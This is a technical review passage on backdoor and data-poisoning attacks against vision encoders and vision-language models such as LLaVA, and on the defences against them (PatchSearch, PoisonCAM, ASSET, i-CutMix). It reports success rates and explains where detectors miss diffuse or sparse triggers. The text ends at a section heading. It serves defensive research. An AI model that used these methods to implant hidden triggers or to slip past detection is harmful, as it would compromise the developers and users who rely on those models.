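A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in free text. It usually consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small adapter that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Developers often take a published encoder and keep it frozen, because further training could damage it. The language model then gets information about the picture only through the encoder, as the first premise requires. It also has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker no longer depends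 on the developer having included the target class. For example, a language model can answer "cat", which a traffic-sign classifier can't.

A backdoor is also harder to pass on to a vision-language model than to a classifier, because a classifier may use an embedding of about 512 numbers, while a vision-language model uses the encoder's more detailed internal features, which can run to over 40,000. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tampered with the encoders used by LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Their attack, BadVision, adds a faint trigger across the whole image and trains the encoder to give triggered pictures the features of one target image, such as a cat lying on a carpet. They counted the attack as successful when the model's caption mentioned the main subject of the target image. On pictures from five datasets, the success rate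 was 100% for LLaVA and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4.

The backdoor also impaired LLaVA's answers to questions about triggered pictures. LLaVA answered nearly 35% correctly in two standard tests, but over a third of the questions were yes-or-no, and it got 54% of those right, close to guessing. On open-ended questions it scored 14.73%. The backdoor transferred from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version without further backdoor training or any loss of success. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran BadVision against LLaVA-1.5 again and measured a 99% success rate without a defence.

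Not every encoder backdoor survives this step. Liu and Zhang also adapted BadEncoder to both models. It succeeded at least 99% of the time in MiniGPT-4 but averaged only 2.2% in LLaVA, whose encoder is a version of CLIP. The tampering also ruined LLaVA's performance on ordinary pictures. Liu and Zhang suggest that this encoder lacked the capacity to learn the backdoor while keeping its normal function. BadEncoder had worked almost perfectly on CLIP in classification, so an attack that works with a classifier may not work with a language model. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different triggers.

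The evidence is weaker for data poisoning. Liu and Zhang tried two poisoning attacks on two CLIP encoders, and the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target image rose by at most about 0.03. They conclude that poisoning can't control the features precisely enough. But they measured similarity to a particular target image, and a poisoned encoder might still move the features of triggered pictures towards a general concept, such as a cat.

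*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) treats tampering with a public encoder as an unrealistic threat. A developer can compare the weights with the official copy, or compare checksums, which are short codes computed from the files and change if the weights do. Either check is easy and effective against someone who republishes a tampered copy of a well-known encoder. Neither helps if the official provider planted the backdoor or trained on poisoned images, since the official copy would then contain the backdoor too.

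### Scanning the classifier instead of the encoder

If classifiers inherit the backdoor, a defender might try to detect it by building a classifier on the encoder and scanning it with an existing tool. Two groups tried this with Neural Cleanse and ABS. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that can push the output towards one label, then builds a candidate trigger from them. It scores the classifier by how often the candidate trigger works, and a score above 0.88 counts as a backdoor. Neural Cleanse uses a threshold of 2.

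The first three rows of the table below show ABS scores alongside the Neural Cleanse scores that Feng and colleagues got for their tampered encoder. Zheng and colleagues scanned classifiers built on encoders poisoned by the SSL-Backdoor and CTRL attacks, with airplanes as the target class. All the encoders were trained on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor in the encoder | Classifier's task | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
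|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering, target "one" | SVHN | **2.18** | **1.00** |
| Tampering, target "one" | STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Tampering, target "one" | Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| SSL-Backdoor, target "airplane" | CIFAR-10 | **2.05** | **0.89** |
| SSL-Backdoor, target "airplane" | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| SSL-Backdoor, target "airplane" | Traffic signs | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL, target "airplane" | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
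| CTRL, target "airplane" | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| CTRL, target "airplane" | Traffic signs | 1.16 | 0.37 |

The scores in bold are above the threshold. Both tools flagged the same two classifiers out of nine, and the SSL-Backdoor one only barely.

A missing target class explains only some of the failures. STL-10 has an airplane class, yet both tools missed SSL-Backdoor there. The backdoor may have been weak in that classifier, but Zheng and colleagues list no attack success rates beside these scores, so we can't tell. CTRL went undetected even on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to its whole-image trigger.

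The misses on Feng and colleagues' encoder are also hard to explain. If triggered images all land in one small region, an STL-10 classifier should give most of them the same wrong label, and a scanner could in principle find a small pattern that produces it. Feng and colleagues did not report a success rate where the digit was not a class, so their results don't show which labels the triggered images received. The region may lie across a boundary between classes. Or ordinary labels may have been just as easy to produce with a small pattern, and Neural Cleanse only flags a label that stands out from the others.

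Even the clearest detection in the table is uncertain. Jia and colleagues had run Neural Cleanse in nearly the same set-up, with a CIFAR-10 encoder and the digit one as the target. Their SVHN classifier scored 1.34. Their classifiers for traffic signs and STL-10 scored 1.94 and 1.25, although both tasks included the target class.

Jia and colleagues also tried MNTD on 20 STL-10 classifiers, half of them built on a backdoored encoder. They trained its detectors on 200 clean and 200 backdoored example classifiers, and the detectors were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. They suspect MNTD failed because their attack never interferes with the classifier's training.

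To scan classifiers, the defender needs labelled images for the attacker's task, which may be private, and a clean result is little evidence about classifiers for other tasks. These are bigger obstacles than computing time. Feng and colleagues needed between 15 and 60 minutes to train each classifier and at most 16 minutes to run either scan. Zero-shot classification and similarity search have no trained classifier to scan.

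## Finding poisoned training images by clustering and patch search

Someone who owns the training images can search them for a backdoor before anyone builds a classifier. Tejankar and colleagues introduced PatchSearch in 2023 on the assumption that a small patch makes poisoned images lie close together in embedding space. If so, pasting the patch onto unrelated images should move them into the same cluster, while pasting an equally small piece of an ordinary photograph should seldom do so.

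PatchSearch tests patches, so it doesn't need poisoned images to stand apart from clean images of the target class. A cluster can contain both poisoned and clean Rottweilers, as long as the search happens to draw a poisoned one. Activation Clustering relies on separating the two groups, so it fails when they are entangled.

### Cutting out a suspicious patch

The owner first trains an encoder on the whole suspect dataset, including the poisoned images, so that the encoder learns the backdoor. The owner then sorts the image embeddings into 1,000 clusters with k-means. K-means starts with 1,000 provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments settle. ImageNet-100 has about 127,000 training images, so a cluster holds 127 on average. There are ten times as many clusters as classes, which leaves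 room for a cluster of Rottweiler images that share the patch.

PatchSearch then needs to know which part of an image put it in its cluster. It uses Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of a picture led a classifier to its answer. A late layer of an image network produces a stack of small maps, and each map *A*ᵏ shows where in the picture a certain feature occurs. Grad-CAM measures how much the score *s* of the chosen class would rise if the values in a map rose slightly, and uses the average as that map's weight. The heatmap *H* is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

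$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Here *i* and *j* give the position in the map, and *Z* is the number of positions. Suppose two maps have weights 0.6 and −0.2. If their values are 2 and 1 where the trigger is, the heat there is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. If their values are 0.5 and 2 at the dog's ear, the sum is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the heat is zero.

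An encoder has no class scores, so PatchSearch sets *s* to the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the centre of its cluster. The cluster centres replace a trained classifier's weights. Grad-CAM then highlights whatever makes the image typical of its cluster, which should be the trigger in a poisoned image and might be a dog's face in a clean one.

PatchSearch cuts out the hottest square of the image, 60 pixels wide by default, and pastes it onto 1,000 test images. The image's poison score is the number of test images that move into its cluster. A trigger might move 700 of them, while a piece of lawn might move only five. The test images come from near the centres of their clusters, which makes them hard to move to another cluster. They don't all have to be clean, so the owner can take them from the suspect dataset.

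### Searching the dataset

Scoring one image means running 1,000 altered pictures through the encoder, so scoring all 127,000 images would take 127 million runs. PatchSearch instead scores two random images from each cluster and gives the cluster the higher of the two scores. It drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters, scores two more images from each remaining cluster, and repeats this until no clusters are left. In total it scores about 8,000 images (2,000 + 1,500 + 1,125 and so on), or 6% of the dataset.

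The search can miss poison if it draws too few images from each cluster. Two random draws include a poisoned image 75% of the time if half of the cluster is poisoned, but only 19% of the time if a tenth is. Tejankar and colleagues tried 100 large clusters instead of 1,000, still with two images from each, on a dataset with ambulances as the target class. None of the 20 top-ranked images was poisoned, but all 20 were when they drew ten images from each cluster.

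PatchSearch takes a patch from each of the 20 highest-scoring images as an example of the trigger, and uses these patches to train a poison classifier, a small network that recognises the trigger wherever it appears. It pastes the patches onto training images at random sizes and positions to make poisoned examples, and uses unaltered training images as clean ones. Some of the unaltered images are already poisoned, so PatchSearch leaves out those with the highest poison scores and stops training early. It then runs five such classifiers on the whole dataset, averages their predictions and removes every image they flag. The owner trains a new encoder on the remaining images.

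This last classifier is needed because poison scores alone don't always separate poisoned images from clean ones. Even when Tejankar and colleagues scored every image in the dataset, for some targets they couldn't catch most of the poisoned images without also removing many clean ones. On CIFAR-10, however, removing the top-scoring tenth of the clusters eliminated all the poisoned images without a poison classifier.

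### Detection and retraining results

A filter's recall is the share of the poisoned images that it removes, and its precision is the share of the removed images that are poisoned. With a BYOL encoder and about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, PatchSearch had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.8%, and removed 1,115 images on average. So it removed about 637 poisoned images and left about 13 behind. It also removed nearly 480 clean images, only 0.4% of the dataset.

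Tejankar and colleagues then retrained encoders on the filtered data. In the table, MoCo-v3 is a version of MoCo that they used with ViT-B, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of tiles. The other encoders are ResNet-18 networks. Each figure is an average over ten target classes.

| Training method | Poison rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PatchSearch | Attack success, clean data | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, PatchSearch |
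|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| MoCo-v3 | 1.0% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MoCo-v2 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| BYOL | 0.5% | 42.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 66.5% | 66.4% |

In every row, the attack success rate fell to within one percentage point of the rate for an encoder trained on clean data. Accuracy on images with the trigger also recovered. For MoCo-v3 at the lower poison rate, it rose from 46.9% to 64.5%, compared with 64.6% for the clean encoder.

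PatchSearch also worked when the target class came from outside the original dataset. In the Food-101 attack, filtering and retraining cut the average number of triggered images wrongly labelled as the target dish from 3,127 to 32, close to the clean encoder's 28. The filter found 99.7% of the poisoned images, with a precision of 54.8%.

*How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) tests an attacker who has no labels and must work out which images belong together before adding a patch to them. On ImageNet-100, PatchSearch reduced the attack success rate to about 2.4% for both versions of this attack, and to 1.7% for an attacker with labels. The premise therefore still held reasonably well when the attacker chose images without knowing their classes.

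### Choosing the patch size without knowing the trigger

The triggers in the main experiments were 50 pixels wide and covered about 5% of the image, so a 60-pixel search window fit them well. A real defender doesn't know the trigger's size. A window that is too small holds only part of the trigger, so pasting its contents onto test images may move few of them to another cluster. A 200-pixel window covers about 80% of each test image, so almost any patch should move the image to another cluster. In both cases, poisoned and clean images get similar scores.

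A window of the right size should therefore make the scores vary most. Tejankar and colleagues measure this variation by the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean corrects for the tendency of larger windows to raise all the scores together. If one window's scores have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 40, the ratio is 0.1. If another's have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 60, the ratio is 3, so the defender should choose the second window. In tests with widths from 10 to 200 pixels, the width with the highest ratio also put the most poisoned images in the top 20.

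With this rule, PatchSearch also worked against larger triggers. BYOL encoders poisoned with triggers 75 and 100 pixels wide put 1,588 and 2,482 of the 4,950 test images into the target class. After the defence, the counts were 25 and 35. PatchSearch also worked when each poisoned image had five copies of the normal trigger, which together covered about a quarter of the picture. The count fell from 1,997 to 42.

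### When the encoder has barely learned the backdoor

A poison score measures how well a patch works as a trigger in the encoder used for the search. If this encoder has learned the backdoor only weakly, the real trigger changes the cluster assignments of few images and gets a low score. With MoCo-v2 and ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 14.2% of the time, and only 52.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. With BYOL, the attack succeeded 42.0% of the time, and 99.5% of the top 20 were poisoned. Taking more or fewer than 20 images from the MoCo-v2 search didn't solve the problem.

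Tejankar and colleagues therefore searched the data with the more vulnerable MoCo-v3 encoder and trained the final MoCo-v2 encoder on the remaining images. The MoCo-v2 result in the table depends on this substitution. For the same reason, they trained the search encoders without i-CutMix, an image-mixing technique that suppresses backdoors during training. The search encoder and the final encoder can differ in both architecture and training method because the search only produces a list of images to remove.

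A failed search therefore doesn't show that the data is safe. The poison may have little effect on the search encoder but a larger effect on another encoder that someone later trains on the same images. A defender can reduce this risk by searching with an encoder known to be easy to backdoor, but the choice of encoder depends on which attacks the defender has in mind.

The search encoder may not need full training. In a BYOL encoder with Rottweilers as the target, the trigger misdirected 3,145 test images after 60 of the 200 passes through the training data, and 1,927 at the end. With ambulances as the target, it misdirected 285 after 60 passes, 1,042 after 100 and 896 at the end. Tejankar and colleagues suggest stopping once the backdoor is about as strong as it will be after full training. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that strength directly, and stopping too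 early, such as after 60 passes in the ambulance case, would make the search harder.

### What the defence costs

The search took 1.5 hours on four graphics cards, compared with about 16 hours to train a MoCo-v3 encoder. The full defence also requires training two encoders, one for the search and one for use. An owner who has already trained an encoder on the suspect data can use it for the search if the backdoor in it is strong enough.

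PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images (5% of the dataset) from a clean ImageNet-100, compared with 1,115 to 2,368 in the poisoned experiments. It probably removes more from clean data because it always treats the 20 highest-scoring patches as triggers. If there is no trigger, the poison classifier learns to recognise pieces of ordinary objects and flags other images that contain them. The retrained encoder was only slightly less accurate. For example, its accuracy on images with a trigger patch fell from 64.6% to 63.2%.

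An owner therefore can't treat the removal of thousands of images as proof of an attack. The top-ranked patches are better evidence because a person can look at 20 of them in a minute. If the same coloured square appears in many of them, the owner has found the trigger. If they show different dogs' faces and car wheels, the search has probably found nothing, and the owner may prefer to keep the data.

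### PoisonCAM and cluster activation masking

Grad-CAM sometimes highlights the wrong part of an image, and PatchSearch then cuts out a useless patch. PoisonCAM, which Qian, Xue and colleagues propose in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, replaces this step. They assume that covering the trigger in a poisoned image will move the image from the trigger's cluster to the one that fits its other content. A poisoned image of a Rottweiler, for instance, should move to a cluster of ordinary Rottweiler images.

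PoisonCAM makes 256 copies of an image and blacks out a random 60-pixel square in each. Most squares miss the trigger, so most copies stay in the same cluster. A mask *m*ⱼ gets a score *a*ⱼ of 1 if it moves the copy to a different cluster. Otherwise its score is the copy's distance from the cluster centre, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a mask that hides part of the trigger can still get a fairly high score. The method then averages the scores of all the masks that cover each pixel:

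$$A = \frac{\sum_{j} m_j\, a_j}{\sum_{j} m_j}$$

The mask *m*ⱼ is 1 at the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere. If three masks with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 cover a trigger pixel, that pixel gets 0.9. A background pixel under masks with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 gets 0.1. PoisonCAM cuts out the square with the highest total and then follows nearly the same steps as PatchSearch. Masking adds 256 encoder runs to the 1,000 that each poison score requires.

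To locate the trigger, Grad-CAM estimates a region's importance from gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, while masking measures the effect of removing the region. Qian and colleagues also tried blacking out only some blocks inside each square, which would leave more of the picture visible, but covering the whole square located the triggers best.

Qian and colleagues compared PoisonCAM with their own run of PatchSearch, using the official code and the same poisoned encoders. The table also includes the results that Tejankar and colleagues originally reported for MoCo-v3. Without a defence, Qian and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet-100 succeeded 38.8% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5% and 50.4% of the time at 1.0%. Their attacks on STL-10 succeeded 31.7% of the time.

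| Dataset and poison rate | Method | Images removed | Recall | Precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | PatchSearch, original | 1,567 | 98.8% | 48.3% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | PatchSearch, new run | 12,808 | 84.4% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | PoisonCAM | 1,571 | 98.7% | 49.3% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PatchSearch, original | 2,368 | 99.0% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
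| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PatchSearch, new run | 10,741 | 99.0% | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PoisonCAM | 2,215 | 99.1% | 64.3% | 1.1% |
| STL-10, 5.0% | PatchSearch, new run | 744 | 98.5% | 62.5% | 5.1% |
| STL-10, 5.0% | PoisonCAM | 332 | 99.1% | 78.6% | 4.1% |

PoisonCAM is much more precise than the new run of PatchSearch but about as precise as the original, so its advantage depends on which results better reflect PatchSearch's performance. For Rottweilers at a poison rate of 0.5%, Tejankar and colleagues found that all of the top 20 images were poisoned, while only 10% of the top 20 patches in the new run contained the trigger. PoisonCAM reached 95%. Since the new run used the official code, the gap suggests at least that PatchSearch is less reliable than it first appeared.

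PatchSearch's effect on the final encoder varied by target. In the new run at 0.5%, it left an attack success rate of 24.5% for laptops and 15.1% for pirate ships, and these two targets account for most of the 4.8% average. For six of the other eight targets, the rate was at most about 1%. Removing almost 13,000 images also lowered clean accuracy from 69.3% to 66.9%, while the PoisonCAM encoder reached 69.7%. A defender therefore has some reason to prefer PoisonCAM's masking to PatchSearch, particularly if the heatmaps look scattered.

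### Triggers and images that don't fit the premise

Tejankar and colleagues say that their defence, PatchSearch, assumes a patch trigger smaller than the objects in the pictures. An attacker can break this assumption by spreading the trigger out. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) tests PatchSearch against its own attack, which puts an object from the target class and a trigger side by side on an unrelated background. In one version, the trigger is a large, faint pattern covering the area beside the object. PatchSearch found 17 of the 650 poisoned images. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 71.7% of the time.

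A square cut from such a trigger holds only part of the pattern, and pasting that part onto another image probably isn't enough to move that image to another cluster. CTRL's whole-image trigger should cause the same difficulty. Li and colleagues also made that trigger weaker in the training images than at test time, so PatchSearch would test only a small piece of the weak version. Masking doesn't solve this problem, because a 60-pixel square hides only about 7% of a trigger that covers the whole image.

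Patch triggers can also escape detection if the rest of the image varies enough. When *CorruptEncoder* used an ordinary patch, PatchSearch found 37.1% of the poisoned images, compared with 83.7% for SSL-Backdoor in the same test. The attack's success rate was 89.9%, compared with 14.3% for SSL-Backdoor, so a weakly learned backdoor can't explain the low recall. *CorruptEncoder* attributes the low recall to the unrelated backgrounds, which add varied features to the patches. SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images all show the same kind of object, which helps them group together.

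Noisy Alignment also combines different pictures in one image, and PatchSearch did even worse against it. Chen and colleagues poisoned about 650 images in ImageNet-100 and ran the defence with MoCo and SimSiam:

| Training method | Images removed | Recall | Precision | Attack success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 38,710 | 46.3% | 0.8% | 61.0% |
| SimSiam | 28,666 | 49.1% | 1.2% | 77.1% |

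With MoCo, PatchSearch discarded about 30% of the dataset and had a recall of 46.3%, only about one and a half times what discarding the same number of images at random would achieve. With SimSiam, its recall was about twice as good as chance. Noisy Alignment uses a small, visible patch, and in the main experiments it succeeded 84.8% of the time with MoCo v2 and 97.1% with SimSiam, so an invisible trigger or a weak backdoor can't explain why PatchSearch missed so many poisoned images.

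### Very small amounts of poison

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch at poison rates of 0.5% and 1.0%. Lower rates are less of a worry with SSL-Backdoor, the attack they had in mind, because it hardly works at 0.05%. But newer attacks need less poison. Noisy Alignment still succeeds more than half the time at 0.2%, which is about 250 images in ImageNet-100. If those images are scattered over many clusters, two draws per cluster will often miss them, and the search may not collect 20 good examples of the trigger. A run by Qian and colleagues hints at this problem, with PatchSearch's recall falling from 99.0% at a poison rate of 1.0% to 84.4% at 0.5%.

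A filter also has to find nearly all the poisoned images, because a recall of 80% or 90% can leave enough of them for the attack to work. Li and colleagues removed about 80% of the poisoned images from CIFAR-10 with a filter that looks for dense groups. The attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time on an encoder retrained with the roughly 100 that remained, which made up 0.2% of the dataset. In the BYOL experiment, PatchSearch left about 13 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, and the backdoor disappeared.

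These experiments used far smaller datasets than those that need automatic filtering. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, more than 3,000 times as many as ImageNet-100 contains. With 1,000 clusters, each would hold 400,000 images on average, and drawing two from each would reveal very little. A defender would need many more clusters or many more draws. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) similarly describes Activation Clustering as untested on massive unlabelled datasets.

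## Filtering without assuming a patch, and training that resists poisoning

A defender who has some known clean images can filter a dataset without guessing what the trigger looks like. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that poisoned images differ from clean ones in some way, and that a small clean sample is enough to teach a network the difference. This sample, called the base set, has 1,000 images and needs no labels.

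They support the premise with Le Cam's bound, a classical result in statistics. If half the images come from a clean distribution *P*₁ and half from a poisoned one *P*₂, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the trigger never occurs in clean images, TV is 1 and the lowest error rate is 0. A perfect detector therefore exists, but the bound doesn't show how to find it.

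### Two goals that cancel on clean images

ASSET trains a detector network that outputs *k* numbers for each image *x*. Its loss is the variance of those numbers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\right)^2$$

Outputs of (1, 1, 1) give a loss of 0, and outputs of (4, 1, −2) give a loss of 6. Training alternates between lowering the loss on a batch from the base set and raising it on a batch from the suspect dataset. Clean images in the suspect dataset resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Nothing in the base set resembles a triggered image, so the loss on poisoned images keeps rising.

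This simple version fails in two cases. If poison is rare, a suspect batch contains little of it, and the step that raises the loss acts mostly on clean images. If a backdoor takes a long time to learn, as CTRL's does, the detector has to train for so long that it memorises which images came from which set and gives every suspect image a high loss.

Both problems would disappear if the second step used only poisoned images, and ASSET approximates this with an inner loop. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, then, for each batch, trains a small network on that model's outputs to score base-set images 0 and suspect images 1. Clean suspect images resemble those in the base set, so their scores stay between 0 and 1, while poisoned images score close to 1. ASSET then raises the detector's loss only on the images whose scores stand out most. The small network has only 128 hidden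 units, which limits how much it can memorise.

A defender using ASSET doesn't need to know the poison rate, as long as it is below half. ASSET sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a normal distribution to the losses of the other half, and flags every image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that distribution.

### Detection on CIFAR-10

Pan and colleagues tested three attacks on SimCLR. One pasted a checkerboard patch and another pasted SSL-Backdoor's coloured square, each on half the images of the target class (2,500 images). The third was CTRL, with 500 images. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each filter caught. The older filters come from supervised learning, and Pan and colleagues adapted them to work without labels. Beatrix checks for unusual correlations between an image's features.

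| Filter | Checkerboard | Coloured square | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 6.7% | 9.9% | 36.8% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 5.8% | 6.2% | 20.2% |
| Beatrix | 0.9% | 2.8% | 73.4% |
| ASSET | 91.5% | 96.0% | 97.4% |

ASSET flagged fewer than 0.7% of the clean images in each test. Against CTRL, it removed about 487 of the 500 poisoned images and about 340 clean ones.

They then retrained the encoders on the filtered data. MAE, in the last row, is a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture.

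| Training method | CTRL images caught | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 97.4% | 61.4% | 2.5% |
| MoCo-v3 | 98.2% | 56.3% | 3.7% |
| BYOL | 94.6% | 39.7% | 4.4% |
| MAE | 97.2% | 15.9% | 3.4% |

Encoders trained on clean data scored between 1.1% and 1.9%. The paper gives the undefended SimCLR rate as 81.4% in another table, but the defence clearly works with either figure.

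ASSET also found poison that had hardly affected the encoder. With MAE, the coloured square caused 104 test images to be classified as the target class, compared with 70 for a clean encoder, yet ASSET caught 98.2% of the poisoned images. PatchSearch works less well here because it relies on the trigger working in the search encoder.

The number of detector outputs, *k*, was ten in these tests, the same as the number of classes. A defender with unlabelled data may not know how many classes there are. Pan and colleagues tried values of *k* from 5 to 1,000 against CTRL, and ASSET always caught more than 92% of the poison. But at 1,000 outputs it also flagged 2.8% of the clean images, or about 1,400.

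The evidence on very low poison rates comes from supervised learning. Pan and colleagues poisoned between 25 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with two standard attacks, and ASSET never left more than 17 poisoned images in the dataset. They found that leaving more than 30 could keep the attack success rate above 30%. An unlabelled dataset with only 25 poisoned images would be a harder test than the SimCLR experiments, which used 500 or 2,500.

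### When the clean set doesn't match

The base sets came from the test images of the same datasets, so they matched the clean training images as closely as possible. Someone who collects pictures from the web has no such matching test set. If the base set contains only daylight photographs and the suspect dataset also includes night scenes, nothing offsets the rising loss on the night scenes, so ASSET would tend to flag them as poison.

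Drawing the base set from the suspect data would fix the mismatch but could include poisoned images. At a poison rate of 0.5%, a random thousand images would include about five poisoned ones, and training would lower the loss on their trigger too. A person could check the thousand images by eye and remove any with a strange patch, but would miss an invisible trigger like CTRL's. A filter that makes no assumption about patches is most useful against such triggers.

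Chen and colleagues object in *DEFUSE* that matching clean data is typically unavailable in practice. The closest evidence on how a mismatch affects a defense comes from *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), which tests methods that use clean data to remove a backdoor from a trained model. These methods needed high-quality data from the original distribution and were significantly less effective with data from other sources. The paper proposes learning a transformation, guided by the backdoored model, that makes outside images more like the original training set. Because these methods repair models rather than filter images, the result applies to ASSET only by analogy.

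A defender might also build the clean set automatically. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) does this for a developer who trusts neither a downloaded encoder nor the dataset for the new task. It picks a few seed images that behave consistently across a trained model's layers. It then makes the model unlearn the seeds while learning from the remaining images, and adds the image with the highest prediction loss to the clean set, presumably because unlearning clean images damages the model most on other clean images. ASSET also uses two opposing goals, but in the reverse directions. The result depends on the first seeds being clean.

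Trusted images can help a filter catch much more poison. In *DEFUSE*, Chen and colleagues report that PatchSearch caught only 23.1% of SSL-Backdoor's poison in a hard test with 1% of the data poisoned, while an extra classifier they trained with 10,000 clean images caught 98.3%. They also cite a newer filter for unlabelled datasets, Bootstrapped Dual Set Purification (2025), but their main comparison of four defences includes neither it nor ASSET, so their results don't show which filter works best against attacks newer than CTRL.

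### Mixing pictures during training

A defender can also leave the poison in the dataset and change the training so that the encoder learns less from it. Tejankar and colleagues tested this with i-CutMix, which pastes a random crop from one training picture onto another. The premise is that a patch backdoor works because a small region of a picture can determine the encoder's embedding.

The original technique, CutMix, is for supervised learning and mixes the labels of the two pictures in proportion to their areas. i-CutMix has no labels, so it treats each picture as its own class and mixes the matching losses. If λ is the share of the composite that shows picture *A*, and the rest shows picture *B*, the loss is

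$$\ell = \lambda\,\ell_A + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_B$$

Here ℓ_A is the loss for matching the composite with another copy of *A*, and ℓ_B is the same for *B*. If a piece of a laptop covers 30% of a dog photograph, the loss for the dog has a weight of 0.7 and the loss for the laptop has a weight of 0.3.

Tejankar and colleagues trained encoders on the poisoned ImageNet-100 data with and without i-CutMix. They also tried filtering the data with PatchSearch before training with i-CutMix. They averaged the results over ten target classes.

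| Training method | Poison rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, i-CutMix | Attack success, both | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, i-CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| MoCo-v3 | 1.0% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| MoCo-v2 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| BYOL | 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 66.5% | 67.0% |

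i-CutMix cut the attack success rate by a factor of about six or seven in every row, and it made the encoders more accurate on clean images. A developer therefore has a reason to use it even without suspecting an attack. But it doesn't remove the backdoor. At the lower poison rate, the MoCo-v3 encoder still sent 242 triggered images to the target class, compared with 15 for a clean encoder trained the same way. Doubling the poison nearly doubled what remained.

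These tests used only SSL-Backdoor's patches. CTRL's trigger covers the whole image and doesn't depend on a small region, so the premise gives no reason to expect the same protection against it. It is also unclear whether the protection extends to Noisy Alignment, the 2025 attack that hides its poison in composite pictures. Chen and colleagues claim that this attack withstands common backdoor defences.

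### Why real crops help and black boxes don't

Tejankar and colleagues tested which component of i-CutMix weakens the backdoor. They used MoCo-v3 with Rottweiler as the target class and counted how many of 4,950 triggered images were classified as Rottweilers. The last three versions in the table drop the mixed loss and match the composite image only with its main picture.

| Training | Triggered images sent to the target | Clean accuracy |
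|---|---|---|
| No i-CutMix | 1,412 | 70.5% |
| Full i-CutMix | 268 | 75.6% |
| Real crops, no mixed loss | 104 | 71.4% |
| Black boxes, no mixed loss | 1,333 | 71.5% |
| Random noise, no mixed loss | 1,480 | 70.5% |

The pasted crops provide the protection, and the mixed loss mainly improves accuracy. Tejankar and colleagues believe that crops from other images force the encoder to use the whole image instead of relying on small patches. The results show that covering part of the picture is not enough, since black boxes and noise also cover it but don't give the same protection.

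Pasting a crop from one image onto another may also weaken the link between the trigger and Rottweilers that the attack depends on. A crop from a poisoned Rottweiler picture may carry the trigger onto a photograph of a laptop, so that the trigger no longer appears only with Rottweilers. Pasting black boxes or noise can't spread the trigger to other images.

This alternative would also explain why the backdoor was weaker without the mixed loss (104 images, against 268 with it). The mixed loss makes the composite match the poisoned Rottweiler picture to some extent, but without it the composite only has to match the laptop, so the encoder learns to ignore the trigger. Using only crops from clean pictures for pasting would distinguish between the two explanations.

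A second experiment favours the original explanation. Tejankar and colleagues trained encoders on clean data and used PatchSearch to measure how many images each ordinary patch could move to another cluster. i-CutMix lowered the summed scores of the strongest patches from every class by 71.3% for BYOL and 45.4% for MoCo-v3. The data contained no trigger, so i-CutMix reduces the influence of small regions in general. Both effects may contribute to the defence.

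### Other alterations and limits on training

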